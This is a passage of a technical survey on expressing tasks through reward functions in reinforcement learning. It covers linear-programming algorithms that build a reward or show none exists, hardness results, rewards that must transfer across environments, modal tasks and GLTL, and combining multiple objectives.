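At the other extreme, the environment is shaped like a tree, so only one path leads to each state. The last state-action pair then identifies the whole trajectory, and Alice can express any ordering of N-step trajectories by giving reward only at the last step. Skalse and Abate object that writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and reinforcement learning is meant to work without that knowledge.

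### Whether the whole ordering matters

Skalse and Abate argue for using orderings because training rarely finds the optimal policy. Subramani and colleagues add that orderings are the finest-grained measure they know of, since a set of acceptable policies discards the ranking within the acceptable and unacceptable groups. The rankings M X M X and X M X M support this.

The contrary view is that a designer often cares only about the final behavior. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) gives this view some support by proving that a task can have optimal policies even when no reward reproduces its preferences. In one example, any chance of a particular disaster makes a plan worse than every plan without that risk, and the risk-free plans are ranked by expected utility. This ranking gives "the best policy"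 a clear meaning, but an expected reward cannot reproduce it across all possible probabilities, because a small enough chance of disaster would lower the expected reward by less than some gain elsewhere would raise it.

Suppose Alice wants the impossible ranking π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₂, π₂₁ from the alternating example. A reward of 3 for a₁ in both states ranks the first two policies correctly and swaps only the last two. The swap doesn't matter to her if she is confident that training will end at π₁₁ or π₁₂, but it could matter a great deal if training might stall at π₂₂ or π₂₁, as in the grid world with the fire.

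Looking only at the optimum also has a practical problem. The simple construction that makes a chosen policy optimal requires Alice to know that policy already. If she is using reinforcement learning to discover it, she has to start by judging which behaviors are better than others.

Karwowski and colleagues provide some evidence that it matters when optimization stops. In a sample of small environments, they optimized an imperfect substitute for the true reward with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the policy's score on the true reward was lower at full pressure than at its earlier peak. That percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, but in those cases the designer would have preferred a policy that was not optimal for the reward she gave.

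Requiring a reward to order every policy correctly, including stochastic ones, is too strict. Suppose two rewards both give 0 for a₂. The first gives 3 for a₁ in both states, while the second gives 3 for a₁ in s₀ and 1.5 in s₁. They rank the four deterministic policies identically. But a policy that always takes a₁ in s₁ and takes it with probability 0.7 in s₀ has value 4.8 under the first reward and 3.8 under the second. Since π₁₂ has value 4 under both, the stochastic policy ranks above π₁₂ under the first reward and below it under the second.

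Restricting attention to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove such disagreements. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards never rank a pair of nearly optimal stochastic policies in opposite ways, they rank all such policies identically, unless one reward gives them all the same value. Geometrically, even a small patch of the rectangle contains enough points to determine the arrow's direction. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a ban on all reversals "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. They suggest counting a reversal only if the two policies differ in true value by more than some margin. In the example, a designer who wants the first reward but chooses between policies using the second loses at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 6.

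A partial ordering avoids both extremes. Alice can list only the comparisons that might plausibly matter in training, between options that differ enough to be worth ranking, and the test then applies only to that list. But she may not predict correctly what training will produce. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that, after better tuning, learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A designer who had listed only comparisons between ways of running would not have ranked the cartwheel.

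## Algorithms that build a reward or show that none exists

Gordan's theorem settles whether a list of comparisons has a suitable reward, but Alice still needs the reward itself. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm for each of the three kinds of task. Each algorithm either produces a reward that expresses the task or reports that none exists. All three run in polynomial time in any finite environment, provided that rewards can be any real numbers (their Theorem 4.3). They use linear programming, the standard method for maximizing a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, which suits the problem because every policy's value is linear in the unknown rewards.

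### The program for a set of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues compare the good policies only with their nearest bad neighbors. Comparing every good policy with every bad one is infeasible in all but tiny environments, since a ten-by-ten grid with four actions already has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. The algorithm works as follows on the equal reading.

1. List the "fringe", which consists of every bad policy that differs from some good policy in exactly one state.
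2. Compute the occupancy ρ of each good policy and each fringe policy. This means solving one system of linear equations per policy.
3. Choose one good policy as a reference, with occupancy ρ₀. For every other good policy, write the equation R · ρ = R · ρ₀.
4. For every fringe policy, write the inequality R · ρ + ε ≤ R · ρ₀. The number ε is the margin, and it is the same in all the inequalities.
5. Find the R and ε that satisfy all of this with ε as large as possible.
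6. If ε is positive, return R. If it is zero, report that no reward exists.

The margin is there because linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities. Without it, a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy every constraint.

The published pseudo-code omits a limit on the size of the rewards, which the program needs. Without a limit, if some reward achieves a positive margin, doubling the reward doubles the margin, so the margin has no maximum. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) solves a related program and requires every reward to lie between −1 and 1. Alice can still express the same tasks under this restriction, because scaling a reward down doesn't change any comparison.

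A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbors that differ from it in one state, so the fringe has at most that many members per good policy. Abel and colleagues give a bound of |A| per good policy, which omits the number of states. In the ten-by-ten grid, a single good policy has 300 neighbors, but their bound allows only four. The theorem still holds because the larger bound is also polynomial.

The range reading removes the equations and requires every good policy to have a higher value than every fringe policy. Instead of writing an inequality for each pair, Alice can add an unknown threshold c to the program and require values of at least c + ε for good policies and at most c for fringe policies.

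### Why the fringe is enough

The program has no constraints for most of the bad policies, so we need to prove that the reward it returns ranks them below the good ones. The proof uses policy improvement again. Suppose that under the returned reward every good policy has a higher start-state value than every fringe policy.

We can improve any good policy one state at a time until it is optimal from every state, and its start-state value never falls along the way. If any step produced a bad policy, the first bad policy would belong to the fringe and its start-state value would be at least as high as that of the good policy just before it, which contradicts the assumption. So the final policy is both good and optimal from every state.

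Any other policy that is optimal from every state must be good too. As in the connectivity argument, one-state swaps link the two through optimal policies only, and the first bad one among them would be a fringe policy with the highest possible value. (Abel and colleagues write as if there were a single optimal policy and skip this step.)

Any bad policy can be improved step by step until it is optimal from every state. The final policy is good, so the path must enter the good set at some point. The last bad policy before that point is in the fringe, and its value is at least that of the original policy. Every good policy beats this fringe policy and therefore beats the original bad policy.

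Conversely, each constraint in the program is one of the task's requirements, so any reward that expresses the task satisfies all of them with a positive margin. Therefore, if the maximum margin is zero, no such reward exists.

### Two cases by hand

In the alternating two-state environment with γ = 1/2, suppose actions a₁ and a₂ earn rewards p₁ and p₂ in s₀, and q₁ and q₂ in s₁. Bob's discounted number of visits is 4/3 for s₀ and 2/3 for s₁, so the value of πᵢⱼ is (4/3)pᵢ + (2/3)qⱼ.

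Suppose first that Alice accepts π₁₁ and π₁₂: Bob must take a₁ in s₀ and may do as he likes in s₁. The fringe is π₂₁ and π₂₂. With π₁₁ as the reference, the constraints are

V₁₂ = V₁₁, which means q₁ = q₂

V₂₁ + ε ≤ V₁₁, which means ε ≤ (4/3)(p₁ − p₂)

V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₁, which means ε ≤ (4/3)(p₁ − p₂) + (2/3)(q₁ − q₂)

Since q₁ = q₂, the last two lines agree. With rewards between −1 and 1, the best choice is p₁ = 1 and p₂ = −1, which gives a margin of 8/3. Alice can set both rewards in s₁ to 0. The two good policies then have value 4/3, and the two bad ones have value −4/3.

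For XOR, the good policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, and the fringe is π₁₁ and π₂₂. With π₁₂ as the reference, the constraints are

V₂₁ = V₁₂, which means (4/3)(p₁ − p₂) = (2/3)(q₁ − q₂)

V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂, which means ε ≤ (2/3)(q₂ − q₁)

V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂, which means ε ≤ (4/3)(p₁ − p₂)

The equation turns the last line into ε ≤ (2/3)(q₁ − q₂). Adding this to the line above gives 2ε ≤ 0. A reward of 0 everywhere attains ε = 0, so the maximum ε is 0, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

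When the margin is zero, a linear-programming solver also supplies a multiplier for each constraint. These multipliers are the weights in Gordan's theorem, and the constraints with nonzero weights cannot all be satisfied at once. Alice can use these constraints to see which part of her task to give up.

### Orderings need no fringe

For a policy ordering, Alice writes R · ρ ≥ R · ρ′ + ε for each pair in which she ranks π above π′, R · ρ = R · ρ′ for each tie, and no constraint for unranked pairs. The rest of the procedure is the same. The constraints are exactly the comparisons she made, so she needs no argument about neighbors.

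For trajectory orderings, discounted counts again replace occupancies. This program is the simplest of the three because Alice can write it without knowing any transition probabilities. The formula printed in Abel and colleagues' paper needs correcting. It requires the difference between two returns to be at most ε, which any reward satisfies once ε is large. The better trajectory's return should instead exceed the other's by at least ε.

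### Polynomial in the length of what?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, which here is a description of the environment and the task. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the same condition to finding an optimal policy by linear programming. The probabilities, rewards and discount must be rational numbers, and the running time depends on their length when written out.

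The task description can be very long. A complete policy ordering lists |A|^|S| policies, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the list takes time exponential in the number of states. A list of acceptable policies can also be long even when the rule behind it is simple. With 20 states and three actions, "never take a₃" allows 2²⁰ policies, just over a million, and Alice would have to list them all. A penalty of 1 for taking a₃ expresses the same task if every policy reaches every state.

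Short descriptions don't always make the problem easy, though. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, describe a task by the actions that are admissible in each state. The designer looks for the smallest change to an existing reward, measured by Euclidean distance, after which every nearly optimal deterministic policy takes only admissible actions in the states it reaches. If the change could be any size, heavy penalties would easily achieve this. But the paper proves that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, as is getting within a factor of roughly √(|S||A|) of it, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do either unless P = NP. The designer doesn't need to make all the admissible policies optimal, so she has to work out which of exponentially many she can favor with the smallest change.

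### Rewards with only two values

Theorem 4.3 assumes that rewards can be any real numbers. Abel and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 shows that if every reward must instead be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward function satisfies a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard.

The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about rewards. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three terms. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one term true in every clause. In the translation, Bob makes a single choice in the start state, so a policy is just an action. Each action leads at random to one of several terminal states, and the reward depends only on which one he reaches, so comparing policies means comparing their average rewards.

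- Two of the actions lead with certainty to two special terminal states. Alice ranks the second action above the first, which forces their rewards to be 1 and 0.
- Each variable x gets two terminal states, one for "x" and one for "not x", and an action that leads to each with probability 1/2. Alice ranks this action strictly between the first two. Its average reward must then be 1/2, so exactly one of "x" and "not x" has a reward of 1. The rewards now encode an assignment of true and false.
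- Each clause gets an action that leads to the states for its three terms with equal probability. Alice ranks it above the action worth 0, so at least one of the three terms must be true.

A suitable reward exists if and only if the clauses can all be true together. The published proof starts from a version of 3-SAT in which no clause mixes negated and plain variables, but its constraint for negated clauses wrongly forces one of the negated terms to be false instead of true. Treating all clauses alike, as above, repairs the proof and removes the need for the special version.

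Allowing fractional rewards removes the difficulty. Alice can give "x" and "not x" a reward of 1/2 each, for every variable, and all her comparisons hold whether or not the clauses can be true together. Restricting rewards to two values is not always a problem, since the earlier construction from menus of allowed actions uses only 0 and −1.

### How often random tasks are expressible

Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random tasks to see how common inexpressible ones are. The default environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and the default task had two good policies. They varied six factors one at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of good policies, the randomness of the transitions, and the "spread" of the good policies, which is roughly how many states they differ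 in. For each data point, they measured what share of 200 random sets of good policies was expressible, under both the equal and the range readings.

The share was below one in nearly every setting, and clearly higher under the range reading. It fell as the sets grew and as the good policies became more spread out. The authors found the second trend most striking, but they warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

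For the equal reading, the menu rule predicts much of this without sampling. If every policy reaches every state, the earlier share of one expressible pair in ten holds for the default size. Adding a fifth state lowers it to about one in 24, and adding a fourth action instead lowers it to about one in 21, while the discount factor and the transition probabilities make no difference. The paper presents the experiment as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases. But two policies drawn at random differ in 2.7 of the four states on average, and a designer's acceptable policies would often differ in fewer.

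### Learning from a designed reward

The second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the program produces. The agent moves on the textbook four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, and it slips sideways with probability 0.35. Alice accepts two extremely cautious policies, under which an agent next to the fire moves at right angles to the direction it needs and relies on slipping to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. It trained for 250 episodes of 10 steps each, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

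The agent soon learned one of the two acceptable policies with the designed reward, but settled slightly further from them with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. This does not show that the designed reward is better in general, because the score measured closeness to the acceptable policies, which the usual reward was never meant to single out. Abel and colleagues say that the two rewards convey different objectives. The designed reward also gives the agent a lot of help, since Alice had to know the good policies before she could run the program.

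### Choosing among rewards that work

An expressible task has infinitely many suitable rewards, and some are much easier to learn from than others. Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random rewards for the same grid with less slipping. Only 5,000 (0.05%) made the target policy optimal, and Q-learning approached that policy at very different speeds under these rewards. Their linear program maximizes the gap between the target action and the next best one in every state, which is a different margin from the one Abel and colleagues use. It also requires the target policy to remain optimal at a lower discount factor, so that the agent needs less foresight to find it. With the resulting reward, the agent took 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 with the textbook reward.

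*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) adds a limit on how many states may carry a reward, so that people can read and check the reward function. Linear constraints still ensure that any policy optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the original one. Within these constraints, the program maximizes "informativeness", a measure of how clearly the right actions stand out to an agent that looks only a few steps ahead. Choosing the best states to reward is a hard combinatorial problem, so a greedy algorithm adds them one at a time.

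In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) redesign the reward during training to suit the agent's current policy. In two small navigation tasks, averaged over 40 runs for the first and 30 for the second, agents learned faster than with fixed rewards. Devidze et al. caution that a changing reward could also make learning unstable.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* considers a designer whose model of the agent is slightly wrong. The designer has a fixed budget of rewards to add to those the agent already receives. A reward that barely makes the desired behavior optimal can fail if the agent breaks a tie the wrong way, perceives the rewards a little differently or optimizes imperfectly. The paper therefore proposes choosing a reward in the interior of the region that produces the desired behavior. Such a reward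 exists if the designer can get the best possible result without using the whole budget. Finding it requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve all such programs in polynomial time.

### When Alice knows less

All these programs need the transition probabilities, except the one for trajectories. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, do without them by settling for a weaker guarantee. They say that one policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a strict difference somewhere. For tasks in which goals and obstacles end the run, they prove that the optimal policy is undominated whenever

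r(obstacle) < r/(1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle term is the return from wandering forever. Ranking the three rewards in the right order is not enough. With γ = 0.9, rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary cell and 0 for the goal are in the right order, but they make entering the lava (a return of −1) better than wandering forever (a return of −9). Of 1,000 random sets of rewards in the right order, 90.5% led to dominated policies in the textbook grid. Alice can't use the inequalities to choose among the undominated policies, so she cannot specify how much risk of lava to accept for a faster route.

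Alice may also be unable to list the policies that make up her task in advance. Two recent papers on automated reward design, *RDA* (2026) and *MLREF* (2026), search for a reward by training agents on candidate rewards and scoring their behavior. In *RDA*, the score measures how well the behavior matches an instruction, such as a text or a video. This works without a list of policies, but if the search has found nothing satisfactory, Alice cannot tell whether to keep looking or whether no suitable reward exists.

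Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, build a trajectory ordering by repeatedly asking a person to choose between two invented trajectories. The reward is a weighted sum of n trajectory features, such as a trip's duration and cost, and each answer rules out the weights on one side of a hyperplane. The method chooses questions whose hyperplanes pass near the center of the remaining region, so the number of questions it needs is proportional to n log κ, where κ increases with the precision required of the weights.

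The method includes only questions that earlier answers leave open, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means the method cannot detect that a task is inexpressible. In the dishwashing example, suppose the features are the discounted amounts of washing and drying. Once Alice says she prefers washing then drying to drying then washing, washing must have the larger weight. This implies that washing twice is better still, so Alice is never asked about it, and the final weights rank washing twice first.

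## Rewards that must work in more than one environment

The linear programs for reward design take one environment's transition probabilities as input, and the reward they return is guaranteed to work only in that environment. Designers often want a reward that works in several. Alice may train Bob in a simulator and then use him in a real building, or send copies of him to a hundred different homes. The reward function then stays the same while the transition probabilities change, which changes every policy's occupancy and value.

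### Pooling the constraints

Suppose Alice has a finite list of environments with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues show in Proposition 4.6 that a polynomial-time algorithm either finds one reward that expresses her task in all of them or reports that none exists. The algorithm solves the constraints from all the environments together, using the same unknown rewards throughout. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the fringe is the same in every environment because it depends only on which policies are good, but Alice must recompute each policy's occupancy for each environment. On the equal reading, the good policies must have the same value within each environment, but that value can differ between environments.

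The pooled constraints can conflict even when each environment's constraints have a solution. The proof of this result, Theorem 4.7, uses two environments, X and Y. In both, Bob starts in s₀ and moves to s₁ or s₂ with probability 1/2 each, whichever action he takes. After that, in X, a₁ keeps him in his current state and a₂ moves him to the other of s₁ and s₂. In Y, a₁ moves him and a₂ keeps him in place. Alice accepts the policies that take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, with either action in s₀.

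In X, a good policy takes Bob to s₁ and keeps him there. In Y, the same policy takes him to s₂. Let the reward depend only on the state, with r₁ for s₁ and r₂ for s₂, and let γ = 1/2. The table compares a good policy with the bad policy "always a₁".

| | Visits to s₁ | Visits to s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy in X | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Good policy in Y | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Always a₁, in X or Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

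The good policy beats "always a₁" by (r₁ − r₂)/4 in X and by (r₂ − r₁)/4 in Y. Setting r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1 expresses the task in X, and swapping the two values expresses it in Y, but no single choice of r₁ and r₂ makes both differences positive.

This example depends on allowing rewards only for states. If Alice can reward actions, she can give 0 for a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, −1 for the other action in each of those states, and 0 for everything in s₀. That reward works in both environments. More generally, if every policy reaches every state in every environment, such a conflict cannot arise for action-based rewards on the equal reading. The menu rule then applies, and its reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for others works whatever the transition probabilities are.

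Abel and colleagues suspected that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions and next states. A policy ordering with a tie confirms this. Let Bob move from s₀ to s₁ with probability p and to s₂ otherwise, and then stay there forever. Among policies that agree in s₀, Alice ranks a₁ in both states first and a₂ in both states last, and she considers choosing a₂ only in s₁ as bad as choosing it only in s₂. If choosing a₂ instead of a₁ lowers the reward by u per step in s₁ and by v per step in s₂, the tie requires pu = (1 − p)v. With p = 1/2 this means u = v, and with p = 1/4 it means u = 3v. Both hold only if u and v are 0, but then all these policies tie. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help, because Bob stays in s₁ or s₂ in both environments.

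Trajectory orderings transfer more safely between environments because their constraints don't involve transition probabilities. If a reward for state-action pairs ranks a list of trajectories correctly in one environment, it ranks them correctly in every other environment with the same discount factor.

Abel and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit. Their own algorithm can find a reward that works in every environment on a finite list, if such a reward exists. It is also debatable whether Alice has the same task in X and Y. The task is the same if she cares about what Bob does in each state, but if she cares about where he ends up, the acceptable policies should differ between X and Y, and a reward for being in s₁ expresses that goal in both.

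### Tasks about what is possible

For some tasks, the acceptable policies change with the environment, and no single ordinary reward works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to avoid states from which it couldn't return, even if it never goes back. They call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophers' term for facts about what could or must happen rather than what does happen.

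Their formal version is a modal reward R◇(s, a, τ), which takes the transition function τ as a third input. It might give −1 for every step Bob spends in a state from which he cannot return to the start under τ, and 0 otherwise. A modal reward is *vacuous* if a single ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way as the modal reward under every transition function. A vacuous modal reward can still vary with τ, for example by doubling every reward in some environments, but this variation never affects the ranking.

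Theorem 3 has two parts. The first is that for any modal reward and any one transition function τ₁, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in that environment the same way the modal reward does. To prove it, let R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ₁). The two functions then give the same reward at every step, so every policy has the same value under both. The second part is that no single ordinary reward does this for all transition functions, unless the modal reward is vacuous. This follows from the definition, since a modal reward is vacuous if an ordinary reward matches it in every environment. The theorem doesn't determine whether a particular task is vacuous, which has to be checked case by case.

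Two small maps settle it for the task of being able to return. Bob starts in a hall, where a₁ takes him to the left room and a₂ to the right room. In either room, a₁ means staying put and a₂ means trying the door. In map A, the left room's door leads back to the hall and the right room's door is locked. In map B, the left door is locked and the right one works. With γ = 1/2 and the modal reward above, two of Bob's policies have these values:

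| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay there | 0 | −1 |
| Go right and stay there | −1 | 0 |

Neither policy tries a door, so each produces the same trajectory in both maps. An ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same value in both maps and cannot rank the policies differently in the two maps. Even a history-dependent reward would fail, because each policy's history is the same in both maps.

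Giving Bob a reward of 1 for each step he spends in the hall would instead reward him for returning, whereas Alice asked only that he be able to return. In both maps, the optimal behavior would be to use the room with the working door and keep coming back, for a value of 4/3. But staying in the open room and staying in the locked one would have the same value, 1.

Skalse and Abate suggest two uses for modal tasks. The first is moving an agent from a simulator to the real world. If the simulator underestimates some danger, an agent that avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state has more margin for error than one that avoids only the unsafe states. The second is avoiding side effects, which designers often describe in terms of what the agent's actions make impossible.

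### A penalty that depends on the odds

Even a task about what actually happens can need a different reward in each environment. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare a reward function to a computer program that takes an environment as input, outputs a policy, and should work on every input. They argue that rewards come closest to this when everything that matters can be measured in a common unit, such as money or time. Outcomes such as a scuffed wall or a dropped fork are harder to measure this way.

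In the paper's example, Bob should maximize his chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action a₁ takes him through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ takes him through a harmless state to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p he enters a different bad state and stays there forever. Under a₁ his chance of success is 0, so a₂ is better whenever p is less than 1.

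Suppose reaching the goal pays 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and γ = 0.8. The values are

a₁: 0.64 − 0.8r

a₂: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

The 4 is the discounted number of steps in the bad state after a slip, 0.8 + 0.64 + … . For a₂ to have the higher value, r must satisfy r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p. The penalty r must therefore exceed 0.16 when p = 0.1 and 0.48 when p = 0.15. When p is 0.2 or more, no positive penalty works, because a₂ leads to at least as many expected steps in bad states as a₁ does. Alice wants a low probability of any bad step, but the reward penalizes the expected number of such steps.

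Littman and colleagues' claim that no reward function creates the right incentives at p = 0.3 holds only if all bad states carry the same penalty. If Alice sets a penalty of 1 for the bad state on a₁'s route and none for the one Bob gets stuck in, a₁ has value −0.16 and a₂ has value 0.64(1 − p), so a₂ is better for every p below 1. But to choose those penalties, she has to know which bad state lies on which route, so she could no longer just label states "bad" and leave the rest to Bob.

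### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues propose that Alice write the task as a formula instead. Their language, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), is a variant of linear temporal logic, which describes whole runs using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The task above becomes "no bad state until the goal". In GLTL, each of these operators has a fixed probability of expiring at every step, so Bob must reach the goal before "until" expires.

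A program translates the formula into a small decision process that tracks progress and ends in either "accepted" or "rejected". Combining this with the environment gives a larger decision process in which the only reward is 1 for acceptance. A single bad step leads to rejection, and further bad steps change nothing. Under a₁, the probability of acceptance is 0. Under a₂, if the operator has a 0.1 chance of expiring at each of the two steps on the way, the probability is 0.81(1 − p), so a₂ is better for every p below 1. The paper's stated choice of a₁ is a slip. The formula works where the shared penalty did not because the larger process records whether Bob has already failed.

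In a grid example, the formula requires Bob to avoid blue cells until he reaches a red one, and then to reach a green one. He walks around a blue barrier to get to red, then straight through the barrier to get to green. The memory needed for this expands the grid's 25 states to 98.

The operators expire so that Bob can learn the task from a finite amount of experience. Under the ordinary "always", a policy that leaves the good state with probability 0.001 per step is certain to fail eventually, while one that never leaves it is certain to succeed, and no fixed number of trials can distinguish every such pair. If "always" expires with probability 0.1 per step, the first policy succeeds with probability 0.991, so mistaking it for the second lowers the chance of success by only 0.009. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*,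 proved that for every GLTL task, an algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

Expiry also makes GLTL depend on the environment more than the title "Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL" suggests. The paper notes that the resulting policies tend to favor finishing quickly. If the operator expires with probability 0.1 per step, a safe detour of five extra steps multiplies the chance of success by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so Bob would accept a 40% risk of hitting a bad state to avoid the detour. With an expiry probability of 0.01, he would accept a risk of just under 5%. Alice therefore needs some idea of the environment's size to choose the expiry probability.

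Alice also needs labels. Yang and colleagues define an environment-generic objective as one that scores sequences of features, with a separate labelling function for each environment that specifies which features hold where. The discounted sum of rewards is also generic by this definition, with the reward function as its labelling function. GLTL has the advantage that its labels are plain facts such as "goal" or "bad", which Alice can often supply without knowing any probabilities. This advantage disappears for a modal task, because labels such as "left room" give the same sequence in both maps, and a label such as "no way back" requires knowledge of the map that Alice lacks.

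### Who has to know the environment

By the first part of Theorem 3, a suitable reward exists in every environment, so one could object that a designer who knows the environment can simply compute it, penalizing the right room in map A and the left room in map B. Skalse and Abate answer that this is laborious and, as with tree-shaped environments, requires knowledge that reinforcement learning is meant to do without.

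The complaint about labor is weak for their own example. In it, the designer lists by hand every state from which Bob can get back, but a computer with a map can find these states quickly by searching backward from the start. The complaint about knowledge is stronger. Many simulators only produce sample transitions, not a complete map to search. And if the simulator is slightly wrong, so is the reward. In the example with the slip, a penalty of 0.2 is enough if p is 0.1, as it is in the simulator. But if p is really 0.15 and Bob keeps learning after he leaves the simulator, he will switch to walking through the bad state.

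Alice might instead have Bob use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from an expert's behavior. But behavior in one environment usually fits many rewards. An expert who always goes left in map A may want to be able to return, or may just dislike the right room. If Bob infers the dislike, he will walk into the locked room in map B. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that a reward learned under one transition function is not guaranteed to produce the right optimal policies under another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion even for unlimited feedback in a single environment.

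Observing experts in several environments helps in learning a reward that transfers to new ones. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which two experts with the same reward and sufficiently different transition probabilities are enough to learn a reward that transfers to any other transition probabilities. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in those probabilities. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues reduce the number of demonstrations by choosing which environment to observe next. Both papers assume that the experts share one ordinary reward. No such reward exists for a non-vacuous modal task, so more demonstrations cannot reveal it.

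A better answer to the objection is to let Bob learn what Alice doesn't know. Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm in which he learns, alongside his main task, how well he could do at a side task such as getting back to the start. He can learn this from experience he gathers while doing other things, without regularly going back. His reward for each step is the main task's reward multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which is 0 if he can't return from the next state. Alice can write this rule once, without a map, because Bob's estimates adapt it to the environment he is in.

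Skalse and Abate have not implemented the algorithm, and the rule as written can fail. If the main task gives Bob a reward of -1 for every step, multiplying by 0 makes a locked room the best place to be, so Alice would have to use positive rewards or subtract a penalty instead. Bob may also have to enter some locked rooms to discover that they are locked. Alice can reset him afterward in a simulator, but she may not be able to in a real building.

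## Trading off several objectives and avoiding risk

In Skalse and Abate's sketch for modal tasks, Bob combines a main task with a side task. Designers often have several aims, such as speed, safety and low fuel use, and can write a separate reward for each. They may also care about both the average return and how much the return varies between runs. In both cases Alice applies some function f to returns, and the result depends on whether she applies it before or after averaging.

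### Before or after averaging

Suppose one policy always returns 5, while another is a gamble that returns 11 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 5.5. If f is the square root, the gamble is better when f is applied to the expected return, f(E[G]), because it scores √5.5 ≈ 2.35 and the safe policy scores √5 ≈ 2.24. The gamble is worse under the expectation of f, E[f(G)], because it scores only (√11 + √0)/2 ≈ 1.66, while the safe policy still scores 2.24.

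*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls f(E[G]) "scalarised expected returns" and E[f(G)] "expected scalarised returns". The two are equal if f is linear. Otherwise, according to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), the first criterion is right if Alice will run the policy many times and cares about the average, and the second is right if she cares about the result of a single run. Most multi-objective research uses the first, as *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) notes.

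With only one reward, applying an increasing f to the expected return never changes the ranking of policies, so the first criterion matters mainly when Alice has several rewards to combine. The second criterion matters even with one reward, because it can make Bob avoid risk.

### Four ways to combine rewards

Let J₁, …, Jₖ be a policy's expected returns under k different Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate consider four objectives, among others:

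- *Lexicographic*: rank policies by J₁, and use J₂ only to break ties, then J₃, and so on.
- *Worst-case*: rank policies by the lowest of their expected returns.
- *Threshold-counting*: set a threshold for each reward and rank policies by how many they reach. (The printed definition has the inequality backward.)
- *Constrained*: maximize J₂ among the policies for which J₁ is at least c. Policies that miss c rank below all of these, in order of J₁.

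In the alternating two-state example with γ = 1/2, the first reward is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the second is the reverse.

| | J₁ | J₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| π₁₂ | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| π₂₁ | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| π₂₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The worst-case objective puts π₁₂ and π₂₁ above π₁₁ and π₂₂, which is the XOR task. Counting how many objectives reach 1/2 does the same. Maximizing J₂ subject to J₁ ≥ 1/2 ranks the policies π₂₁, π₁₂, π₁₁, π₂₂, which also puts π₁₂ and π₂₁ on top. So Alice can combine two simple Markov rewards in a sensible way and end up with a task that no single Markov reward expresses.

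Weighting the two rewards doesn't help. With equal weights every policy scores the same, and with unequal weights the policy that scores highest is either π₁₁ or π₂₂, each of which neglects one of the rewards completely.

### Only weighted sums

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 generalizes this. If some Markov reward ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, in the same order as an objective based on J₁, …, Jₖ, then so does some fixed weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ of the original rewards. The theorem assumes that all the rewards share one discount factor.

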